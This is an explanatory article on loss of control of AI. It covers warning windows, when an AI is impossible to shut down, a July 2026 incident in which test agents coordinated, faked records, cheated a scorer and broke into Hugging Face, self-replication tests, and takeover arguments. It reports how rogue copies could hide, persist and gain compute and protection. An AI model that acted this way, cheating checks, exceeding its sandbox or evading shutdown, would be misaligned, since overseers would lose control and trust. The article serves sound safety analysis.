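# Uncontainable AI and AI Capable of Disempowering Humanity

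## The warning window and the two capabilities that might close it

Uncontainable AI and AI capable of disempowering humanity are two hypothetical kinds of artificial intelligence that researchers study under the heading of "loss of control". An uncontainable AI runs outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it, and the people trying to stop it cannot shut down all its working copies with the effort they are able and willing to make. An AI capable of disempowering humanity could take lasting control of humanity's future even if people, helped by their own AI systems, resisted as well as they could. An AI might be uncontainable without being able to disempower humanity, at least for a while, just as rats in large cities have survived repeated extermination campaigns without gaining any control over those cities.

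The length of the warning window matters because a clear demonstration that an AI system is dangerous helps only if people still have time to act on it. Anyone relying on such a warning needs to know when the window will close, and that date could differ by years depending on which of the two capabilities closes it.

### Misaligned AI and rogue AI

Developers train an AI model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. An automatic process adjusts the model's weights, an enormous file of numbers, until the model's outputs score well on some measure. The resulting behaviour can differ from what the developers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, defines a misaligned system as one that tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. One cause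 of misalignment is a training goal that only approximates the intended one. In one experiment, feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

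Misalignment becomes dangerous when a system is capable enough to protect the goal it has ended up with, by giving false information, hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. Such a system may still be running on its developer's computers, where the developer can switch it off. It becomes a rogue AI only when it runs and acts outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run a model, so this could happen because the AI copied itself to other machines or because a thief or sympathiser copied it.

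This definition deliberately leaves out harm because it has to include a weak AI that has escaped for good, which is uncontainable but can't disempower humanity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* instead defines a "potentially rogue AI" by the catastrophic harm it could do to a large fraction of humans. That would exclude the weak escaped AI but might include a powerful one that still obeys its owner.

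METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, judged that the AI agents of February and March 2026 could not have kept a sizeable rogue deployment running against a determined effort by the company to shut it down. It added that the risk could increase rapidly, in the passage that Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes.

### Warnings, and the time left to act on them

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows the danger clearly enough that it could change what people do. Writers on AI risk use the term loosely. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of precedents from other technologies by the research group AI Impacts, includes one definition that requires a warning shot to be a global catastrophe, alongside the milder term "warning sign" for any event that raises concern. *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry in an online guide to AI safety,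 also distinguishes a narrow sense from a broad one that covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern. If engineers catch an AI trying to escape before it has done any damage, that is a warning shot only in the broad sense.

The historical cases are a reason to prefer the broad sense, because the size of the harm has not reliably predicted the size of the response. AI Impacts describes the harm from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as too small to measure. Yet the accident reinforced a tightening of safety rules that was already under way, and for decades afterwards nobody in the United States began building a new nuclear plant. COVID-19 killed millions, but the suspicion that it came from a laboratory has led only to some efforts to ban the riskiest virus research and no significant change of policy.

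A stricter definition of a warning shot requires that people respond to it. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a question posted to an online forum in 2020, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo counted only events that change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had previously dismissed the risk. A commenter objected that COVID-19 would probably fail this test as a warning about worse pandemics, and that perhaps no future event would pass it for any threat to human survival. Defining a warning shot as one that people heed also makes it meaningless to ask whether people would heed it, a question that the word "could" in the definition above leaves open.

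Kokotajlo also gave an early account of when a warning stops being useful. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argues that the date that matters for planning is the day people who want to reduce the risk lose the ability to do so, which may come years before any AI visibly holds power. In one example, a developer has a superhuman AI that is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals will soon build and release their own. There is too little time to talk the rivals out of it, so the outcome is already settled, even though the conquest might take years more. In another, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government can be convinced to take AI risk seriously, although AI is not yet very capable at anything else. He allowed that influence over the future might decline gradually instead of ending on a particular day.

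The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can prevent catastrophe, whether or not anyone notices. The warning window is the time between the first detectable sign of dangerous misalignment and that moment. The window starts when the sign could be detected, even if nobody detects it until later, so a half-year delay in finding it leaves half a year less to respond.

The rest of the work of handling an incident must also fit inside the window. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides this work into detection, verification, response and recovery. The response has two steps, containing the AI and then neutralising it, because an adversarial AI that was only contained could start up again once responders relaxed. In 2025 hardly any of this had an agreed procedure. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency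 Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. They also cautioned that containment might fail if an AI had gained significant control over resources before anyone detected it.

A gradual loss of control would not necessarily be easier to stop. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili said the most dangerous scenario is one in which people lose control so gradually that they notice too late. Her colleague Ritika Verma said people can still intervene and correct course at level 3 of the institute's warning scale, but that this ability may start to break down at level 4, where an AI may be actively concealing what it does.

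### One phrase for two endpoints

The end of the warning window is harder to identify than its beginning, partly because discussions of AI tend to blur two kinds of loss. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes losing control of AI systems from losing the power to shape the world as people want it. According to the paper, many writers imply that the first leads to the second without making clear how. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in levels, and a loss at a lower level need not carry over to a higher one. By that standard, if escaped AI copies are on a country's networks but the country can still feed, govern and defend itself, it has lost control of the copies and kept control of most of what it cares about.

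The definitions that governments work with do not settle when control is lost, so a warning window that ends at "loss of control" could be long, short or already over. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a study for the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that on this wording it had arguably already happened, because nobody is reliably directing an AI that cheats on a test, or the coding agent that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report used a much stricter definition, under which there must be no clear path to regaining control, and no AI then on the market came close to meeting it. The Institute for Security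 and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* places the threshold at the point where a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results.

Stix and colleagues had also noticed that the 2025 wording left it unclear whether a case counted if people could regain control, but only at enormous cost. The 2026 edition counts such cases, defining loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher bases his response plan on those two alternatives. Where recovery is extremely costly, responders contain the AI, if necessary by shutting down networks or power grids. Where recovery would be impossible, the only useful work is making infrastructure harder to seize beforehand. He notes that the impossible cases will not always end in extinction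 or catastrophe, but he expects them to be permanent, with outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

A limited rogue population, meaning a set of uncontainable AI copies that survives but cannot disempower humanity, has no obvious place in this scheme. Regaining control of the copies might be impossible, yet the future that Gruetzemacher associates with "impossible" would not have arrived.

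The scheme that Stix and colleagues propose looks more promising, because it measures severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) separately from persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A limited rogue population would score high on persistence and lower on severity. However, of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios they extracted from 130 works, only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage, and they used that same estimate for both measures. Every scenario therefore lands on the diagonal of their chart, where the worst events are also the most lasting. They concede that severity and persistence need not coincide in general, but think them close enough for these 12, which may well be right. Still, the corner of the chart where an ineradicable but limited AI belongs is empty because of the method, so its emptiness is no evidence that such an AI is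 unlikely.

### A timeline with invented numbers

The length of the warning window can depend heavily on which capability is taken to close it. Suppose, using invented dates that are not a forecast, that an AI system commits a detectable misaligned act in month 0, uncontainable AI exists in month 12, and AI capable of disempowering humanity exists in month 36.

| Month | Event in the illustration | Time left if uncontainable AI closes the window | Time left if AI capable of disempowering humanity closes it |
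|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Detectable misaligned act | 12 months | 36 months |
| 12 | Uncontainable AI | None | 24 months |
| 36 | AI capable of disempowering humanity | None | None |

Suppose also that investigators need three months to find the evidence, that governments need five more to agree on what it means, and that an international limit on AI development takes another ten to come into force. The response is then complete in month 18. Whether that is soon enough depends on the length of the window, since month 18 is six months after the shorter window ends but 18 months before the longer one does.

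Months 12 to 36 may be time already lost or a two-year warning. If the copies that nobody could remove in month 12 were bound to grow into the AI of month 36, then month 12 was the point of no return. As in Kokotajlo's examples, daily life might continue much as before for the next two years, but the outcome would already be fixed. If the copies instead stay limited, people have proof that AI can escape and resist removal while they still control the decisions about building stronger systems.

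We cannot decide between these readings from the dates alone, because the dates don't show where the month-36 AI comes from. It might descend from the rogue copies, or a company might have trained it in the ordinary way, in which case the escape two years earlier did not necessarily close the warning window. The 24-month gap is also only an assumption. Kokotajlo's 2020 question already included the claim that an AI too weak to frighten anyone is only slightly less capable than one strong enough to be sure of taking over. If that is true, the gap may be almost zero.

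Before estimating when either capability might arrive, we need to define what would make an AI impossible to shut down and what an AI would need to disempower a humanity that has AI of its own. The first definition depends on how much people would sacrifice to shut the AI down. We can then ask which capability would come first, by how much, and whether a surviving population of rogue AIs would grow strong enough to take over. The answers determine whether the arrival of uncontainable AI would close the warning window. If it would not, the remaining question is whether people who lived alongside rogue AI for months or years would treat it as a warning or get used to it.

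## What it means for an AI to be impossible to shut down

Every copy of an AI runs on a machine that needs electricity, so people could in principle stop any AI by cutting the power everywhere. That would also shut down hospitals, water pumps and refrigerated food storage. Nobody would do that to stop a spam program, but a government might consider it if the alternative were losing the country. Whether an AI is uncontainable therefore depends on who is trying to stop it, how long they have and how much they would sacrifice.

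### Cost, ability and willingness

Take a particular group of rogue copies, a deadline, and a responder such as a company, a police force or an alliance of states. Let C be the lowest cost at which that responder could stop every working copy by the deadline. This cost includes money and also harm to bystanders, such as the patients whose operations a network shutdown would delay. Let A be the highest cost the responder is able to bear, and W the highest it is willing to bear. The AI is uncontainable for that responder, by that deadline, when

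C > min(A, W)

which means that the cost exceeds the lower of the two limits. If C is greater than A, the responder cannot stop the copies, however much it wants to. If C is within A but greater than W, the responder could stop them at a price it will not pay.

Whether an AI can be shut down may depend on who is trying and what they are willing to spend, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 copies of a rogue AI run on rented and hacked computers around the world. Cloud companies could remove most of them for $50 million, but the last few dozen are so well hidden that only a week-long shutdown of several countries' networks would stop them, at a cost of $30 billion. The AI's developer has neither the money nor the power over national networks to do this. The governments could do it, but they won't while the copies do nothing worse than steal $100 million a year. If the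 copies then start to attack water supplies, the governments may well decide to pay. At that point the AI would stop being uncontainable, even though it would be as hard to find as before.

The deadline matters because copies can multiply while people are removing them. If each copy makes one more every week, responders have to remove over half of the population each week to make it shrink. Removing 75% a week would halve the population weekly and clear 1,000 copies in about ten weeks. Removing 60% a week would shrink the population by only 20% weekly, and clearing it would take about 31 weeks. A real campaign would probably slow down towards the end, since the copies that survive longest tend to be the hardest to find.

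Responders also have to know that there is something to stop. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock their systems down after that summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control fell behind what AI can do. It is more useful to ask what responders would pay to remove a rogue AI once they knew about it than what they pay now. People pay nothing to remove copies they have not noticed, so the second measure would make every unnoticed rogue AI uncontainable, including one that an engineer could delete in a minute. C should then include the work of finding the copies and making sure that none are left.

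### Public files, dormant copies and AI that people depend on

An open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded but nobody is running falls outside the definition. Nobody can recall the file, but a file does nothing by itself, so there is no rogue AI to contain. There is also no rogue AI when somebody downloads the model and runs it under their own direction, even to commit a crime. The file would still make rogue copies of the same model harder to remove, because a public download could replace each copy that responders delete, without anyone having to steal the weights again.

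A dormant copy on a single disk is harder to classify. A reasonable test is whether the AI would run again without a new decision by a person. If a scheduled program will start the copy next month, it makes sense to count it as working, because responders who leave the disk alone have not finished shutting the AI down. A copy on a disk in a drawer, which will do nothing until somebody plugs it in, does not count unless an accomplice has already agreed to restart it, since the accomplice has then already made the decision.

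The remaining case is a system that people could switch off but depend on. For example, one AI in one data centre might schedule a country's electricity supply and its hospital deliveries. As long as it follows its operators' directions, it is hard to replace but not rogue. If it stopped following them, and the operators left it running because switching it off would kill people, it would be uncontainable even though its off switch still worked. It would not have needed to copy itself, hide or steal anything.

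If operators can't shut down an AI this week because they depend on it, the problem might be temporary. Given a year, they could build a replacement and then switch the AI off with little disruption. But if the AI is copying itself across the internet, a year's delay would probably make it harder to remove, so failing to shut it down this week might be the start of a permanent problem.

### The rungs of uncontainability

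An AI that can copy itself might not persist. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria et al., 2025), a benchmark for self-replication, grades AI models on separate scales for replication and persistence, where persistence means that the copying continues across different computing environments. An uncontainable AI must also survive people's attempts to shut it down, and those people can be more or less powerful. For example, the police might be able to shut down an AI that its developer cannot.

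The table sets out five rungs, with what an AI would need at each.

| Rung | Weights | Compute | Money | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a test environment | Can stay on the developer's computers | The developer's own | None | Enough to act before anyone intervenes |
| Running on outside machines | A complete copy outside, either stolen or already public | Processors with enough memory for the model | Rent, unless the AI uses hacked machines | From whoever owns the machines |
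| Surviving one company's response | At least one copy that the company cannot reach or find | Independent of the company, or hidden inside it | Steady income or continued theft | From the company's investigators |
| Surviving police and cloud providers | Copies with many providers in several countries | New machines as fast as the old ones are lost | Payments that survive frozen accounts | False identities or human helpers, and activity that looks ordinary |
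| Surviving a coordinated effort by states | Copies and backups where states cannot or will not search | Machines beyond the reach of the cooperating states | Income that does not depend on regulated banks | Lasting secrecy, or a protector powerful enough to make secrecy unnecessary |

Among the lower steps toward an AI that is impossible to shut down, the biggest is getting its weights out of the developer's data centre. An agent can do a great deal of damage on other people's computers while the model that directs it still runs in that data centre, but the developer can stop it by switching off its own machines. Once a working copy runs elsewhere, switching off those machines is no longer enough. This is a good reason for governments to strengthen the security around model weights, as Somani and colleagues advise.

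The size of a model's weights helps defenders somewhat. At two bytes for each parameter (the individual numbers in the file), a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick and runs on one large processor. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 2,000 gigabytes and a group of expensive processors. An ordinary computer worm can hide on almost any laptop, but a large model needs machines that are scarce and use a lot of power, and whose owners usually monitor their costs. The most capable AIs might therefore be harder to hide than weaker ones, at least until they can run on less hardware.

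At higher levels, the AI's own skill matters less. States can order cloud companies to close accounts, seize machines and cut network links, but they have to agree on what they are dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise asked people playing the top US national security officials to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the exercise, working out who was responsible was key to shaping the international response. A state that suspected a rival government of launching the attack would probably not let that rival's investigators into its data centres. If even one country with enough computers sheltered copies of the AI, whether out of suspicion or in the hope of using them, the copies might survive even if every other country worked together to shut them down.

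An AI does not have to go through these stages in order. If a model's weights are released publicly, they are outside its developer's control from the start, and a government could protect a rogue AI that had never escaped.

Another classification, in Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), sorts cases by what the AI does: breaking in, breaking out, full escape or insider infiltration. Sourbut thinks AI has already broken into other people's systems and broken out of containment, while full escape and insider infiltration remain hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. Breaking out corresponds to the lowest rung, and full escape fits best with the rungs from outside machines upwards. Breaking in has no rung of its own because an AI might use it at any of them. Human criminals break into computers every day, and Sourbut describes the damage as enormous but largely manageable.

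In insider infiltration, an AI might survive a company's response by hiding on the company's own machines instead of escaping. AI safety researchers have a broader term that covers this, "rogue deployment", introduced in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*. It means, roughly, a set of copies running without the safeguards the developer meant to apply, whether inside or outside the company.

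Sourbut's types are useful for describing an incident soon after it happens, when nobody yet knows how hard the AI would be to remove. But "full escape" covers both a copy that a cloud company deletes the next morning and one that survives every government's attempts to remove it. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask who tried to remove the AI and how hard they tried.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

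The main real case so far began when OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, connected to tools that let them act on a computer over many steps. The test environments were meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and data.

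Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version had more safeguards.

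The agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group. Many agents had found illegitimate ways to produce the right answer but believed that an automated scorer would check their method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. The effort was pointless even as a way to cheat, because the company's version of the scorer made no such check, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

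On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not find a file it needed left the first unsanctioned message, a note asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around the same time a team inside OpenAI noticed both the messages and some of the forbidden internet use. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, and the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded the shared service they were using to exchange messages. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, withdrew the agents' access and, as a side effect, wiped the messages. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board.

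Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from a foothold in one part of the system to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July, a day after an alert about activity inside its own network.

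OpenAI then stopped the running tests and blocked new ones. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders ended six workloads that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that carried the agents' messages. It also cut off the research environment's outgoing network connections. By 23 July, its teams reported that everything using that family of research models had stopped, and they had locked the weights away. On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the model that had led the attack. On 29 July, it found one more version from the same family still running and shut it down.

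On the rungs above, the agents clearly left their test environment but got only part of the way to running on outside machines. They ran programs on Hugging Face's servers and used a customer's space at another cloud company as a base, but they controlled all this from OpenAI's computers, where the model was running. In its account of the attack, OpenAI did not report any theft of the weights. The agents stopped when OpenAI stopped the model.

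The agents acted outside anyone's control for days, but OpenAI still controlled the machines they ran on, and failed to use that control only because it did not know it needed to. The term "rogue AI" therefore only partly fits the agents. METR's president, Painter (2026), discussed them in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, at a hearing the subcommittee had titled "Rogue AI".

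The case also doesn't test whether agents could survive a company's response, because these agents were not trying to survive. They showed some skill at concealment. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked records of what the agent had done. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of the technique, and the reasoning they saw was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Nobody knows how the same agents would have behaved if they had been trying to keep running.

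Even without such resistance, the clean-up was slow. The shutdown began on 20 July, 69 days after the first message, and OpenAI needed another nine days to find the last version of the model, even though it was on OpenAI's own machines. Removing the agents' tools without removing the cause of their behaviour also failed. OpenAI wiped the message board on 5 July, but it was back within days because the same model was soon working on the same impossible tasks. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. So one group of agents can make a later group's work easier even after every copy of the first group has stopped running.

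Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, and they checked that these covered the great majority of the relevant activity. But the transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's response, so the account of how the runs were stopped comes from OpenAI itself.

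Scientific American reported that agents had also taken unauthorised actions on the open internet during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. Most of that behaviour came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, and a little from one running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This incident also belongs on the lowest rung.

### Tests of self-replication

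The Hugging Face agents never had to set up a copy of their own model somewhere else. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests that ability by measuring whether models can obtain resources, get their weights out, install a copy on new computers and keep it running there. The best models of the time could do many of the individual tasks, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. These results are old by the standards of the field, and because the institute scored the tasks separately, they do not show whether a model could carry out the whole sequence.

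A test by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, did join several of the steps together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models broke into vulnerable servers, installed a working copy there and had the copy repeat the process. Given a single instruction, the model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a chain across four machines on three continents, with no human help. Within about a year, the success rate rose from 6% with Anthropic's Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, and from 0% with OpenAI's GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Both companies have since produced stronger models.

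This is strong evidence that AI can reach outside machines if their defences are weak and the weights are available. Qwen3.6-27B is a small open-weight model, so the chain did not include stealing its own weights from a guarded data centre, which would be the hardest step for a company's best model. The researchers had also told the models to copy themselves. The success rate for copying does not measure how long the copies would last after a server's owner noticed that something was using all the processing power.

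*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment that tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to, which a test of ability alone does not measure. The agents had ordinary work to do on a group of servers, and their instructions did not mention copying. The experimenters created conditions that might prompt it, such as heavy demand or a shortage of resources, and watched whether the agents would decide to replicate. However, an agent that starts a second copy to handle a heavy workload, with deployment tools it is supposed to use, is doing what an engineer might do, which is very different from escaping.

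METR's assessment of the agents that AI companies were using internally in early 2026 came closest to addressing whether an AI could survive attempts to shut it down. In May 2026, METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but doubted that they could sustain one against a serious investigation. In the terms used here, the agents might start unapproved copies but would not survive one company's response. METR did not need to consider the police or foreign governments, since the company alone would be enough to stop the agents. The agents it assessed predated the research model that led the Hugging Face attack.

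The July events are compatible with that conclusion, but they show how much it depends on the word "serious". Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the agents within hours and almost every copy of the model within days. Before that, it had investigated an alert on 27 June, correctly traced it to the agents and let them continue. An AI that could not survive a determined search might still last a long time if its activity looked like an ordinary technical fault.

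### What states could do against an AI that had spread worldwide

No AI has yet tested the highest rungs, so the evidence there consists of studies and exercises. The most direct is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary study for the research organisation RAND. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world and is an imminent, catastrophic threat to people's well-being or the survival of governments. Vermeer considers three extreme measures that a country could in principle take quickly and alone: using AI to hunt the rogue AI, shutting down the global internet, and setting off an electromagnetic pulse high above the Earth.

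*How to kill a rogue AI*, a news article about the study, lists them in that order, arguably from least to most collateral damage. Using AI against AI could take two forms. "Digital vermin" would be self-modifying programs that spread through networks and compete with the rogue AI for computing power, in the hope of leaving it too little to run. A "hunter-killer" AI would seek out the rogue AI and destroy it. Either might avoid switching off systems that people rely on. But self-modifying programs that can take over computers across the world are very similar to the rogue AI they are supposed to remove, and somebody would have to be able to stop them afterwards.

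Shutting down the internet would be more drastic and still might not work. The internet has no central switch, and Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) reports RAND's finding that a complete shutdown is nearly impossible without devastating economic consequences. Even a successful shutdown would mainly keep the copies from spreading, communicating and receiving money. A copy on a machine that still had electricity could keep running and rejoin the others when the network came back. The shutdown would give people time to search machines one by one, but with most of their own communications down.

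The third measure is a nuclear explosion in space, whose energy pulse would damage electronics over a wide area below, including hospital computers as well as those running the AI. Covering the world would take more than one explosion, and copies of the AI on shielded equipment could survive. Other nuclear powers might mistake the launch for an attack. According to Deep News, RAND identified nuclear retaliation as one of the risks.

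According to Deep News, RAND found none of the three reliable. This does not establish that an AI could survive everything states might do. Vermeer chose measures that one country could carry out quickly. Slower international cooperation might achieve more with less damage. Governments could require cloud companies to check who their customers are, trace the most powerful processors, and repair the security flaws that let the copies spread. This would take months or years and the help of many countries, so it would work better against an AI that was a lasting nuisance than against one about to bring down a government.

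The scale of the threat also determines which of RAND's measures anyone would use. Vermeer's scenario is an emergency in which W, the amount that states would sacrifice to remove the AI, is close to its maximum. A limited rogue population that lived on fraud and stolen computing would not create such an emergency. No sane government would use an electromagnetic pulse against it, even if the pulse were certain to destroy every copy. An AI that does limited harm can therefore be harder to get rid of than a more dangerous one with the same ability to hide, because people would rather tolerate it than accept the damage involved in removing it.

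## What it would take for AI to disempower humanity

Humanity would be disempowered if it lost the ability to decide its own future and could not get it back. A government that tolerates a few thousand rogue copies of an AI because removing them would cost too much still has this ability. It still collects taxes and licenses data centres, and it can change its mind about the copies next year.

To count as disempowerment, humanity's loss of control has to last. If an AI seized a country's power stations and engineers recovered them a month later, that would be a disaster, but people would still be in charge afterwards. The number of deaths doesn't determine whether humanity has been disempowered. A plague that killed a billion people would leave billions more with working governments and the power to choose what to do next. An AI might take control while killing hardly anyone, if it kept people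 fed and housed but could block any decision it opposed. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to decide anything, even if the AI broke down a week later.

An AI could own a lot without disempowering humanity. For example, an AI with a billion dollars and a private island would resemble a rich criminal or a very small state, and humanity already coexists with both.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) outlines two ways superhuman AI might take control of the future, before listing the gaps she sees in the argument. It might destroy humanity rapidly, or gradually accumulate power and resources, perhaps as institutions hand over more and more of their decisions. Either would count as disempowerment here if people could not reverse it. The definition assumes the best possible resistance, but real resistance could be slow and divided, so an AI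 that falls short of the definition might still disempower humanity.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, argued that AI could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. By "defeat" he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody. Many early arguments about AI takeover had relied on an AI vastly cleverer than any person, which could invent new weapons or out-plan every government. Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that AI systems were trying to overthrow humanity and would coordinate to do it, and asked only whether they could succeed.

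Karnofsky imagined an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so when training ends the developer already has enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies. The copies can earn money to buy more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Their population might soon reach billions. Karnofsky compared this to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

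Karnofsky expected AIs to find an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories without fear of shutdown, though he agreed that people trying to switch off the servers would make things harder for them. Human allies might rent the property for them, either for money or under threat. The AIs might also take over the servers of the company running them and fake the signs of ordinary work. A headquarters could then grow until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Eventually the AIs there might build enough weapons to overpower everyone else, or break into enough of the world's computers to disable most other people's equipment.

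He also considered a world in which people had deliberately created very few human-level AIs. Such a world might be no safer, because a single escaped copy would find plenty of computing power for rent and few other AIs competing for it.

### Redoing the arithmetic

Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need. The unit is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation on a computer. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives

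10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

of running time, or 317 million copies for one year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. The number running at once depends on how long training took. If it took 100 days, the same machines could run about 1.2 billion copies for the next 100 days.

He made these assumptions in 2022 about an AI that might arrive around 2036, and chose them to illustrate an early arrival. He assumed a running cost one tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, and a training run about ten times larger than the report expected anyone to be able to afford by 2036.

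Two later estimates by the research institute Epoch AI allow a comparison. The table expresses running costs in eight-hour working days, since a copy that runs around the clock does three of them every 24 hours.

| Quantity | Karnofsky's assumption or result | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the training run | 10³⁰ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest known run |
| Compute for one working day | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | About 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
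| Full-time workers one developer could run | About 950 million | About 7 million in late 2025 |

Of Karnofsky's assumptions, the size of the training run has gained the least support since he wrote. He assumed 10³⁰ FLOP, and the largest known run listed by Epoch AI, Grok 4, used one two-thousandth of that. If each copy needed as much compute to run as he assumed, the compute used to train Grok 4 could run only about 160,000 copies for a year. Training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and if that continued, they would reach his figure in a little under five years. *Counting AGIs*, which tries to estimate how many human-level AIs the first developer could run, extends an Epoch projection that allows for electricity shortages. In that extended projection, the largest possible run passes 10³⁰ FLOP in 2034.

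A single training run is no longer a good guide to how much hardware a company has. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, estimated that the machines OpenAI used to run models could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At that rate, they could perform as much computation in 50 days as was used to train Grok 4.

To convert this into a number of workers, Epoch counted tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion a day. A person thinking at a normal speed produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in a working day, but on software tasks GPT-5 seemed to need between 800,000 and 8 million to do a day's human work. Combining these two measures of a day's work gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the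 daily computing by the median gives the computing needed to run each worker, shown in the table. This is within a factor of about two of Karnofsky's figure, though the range is so wide that the close agreement may be luck.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If one developer's capacity grew at that rate, it would rise from 7 million workers in late 2025 to about 32 million a year later. It would reach Karnofsky's total in 2028 or early 2029, depending on whether a copy that works day and night counts as three workers or one. That would be at least seven years earlier than he assumed.

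However, these workers are not yet equivalent to people. Epoch's 7 million could do only the tasks that AI could already handle. In November 2026 Epoch gave some of its own work to six models, including the two that led its capability rankings, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs that can do the whole job of a scientist or a trader, so having more AIs that can do only part of a job does not by itself bring his scenario closer.

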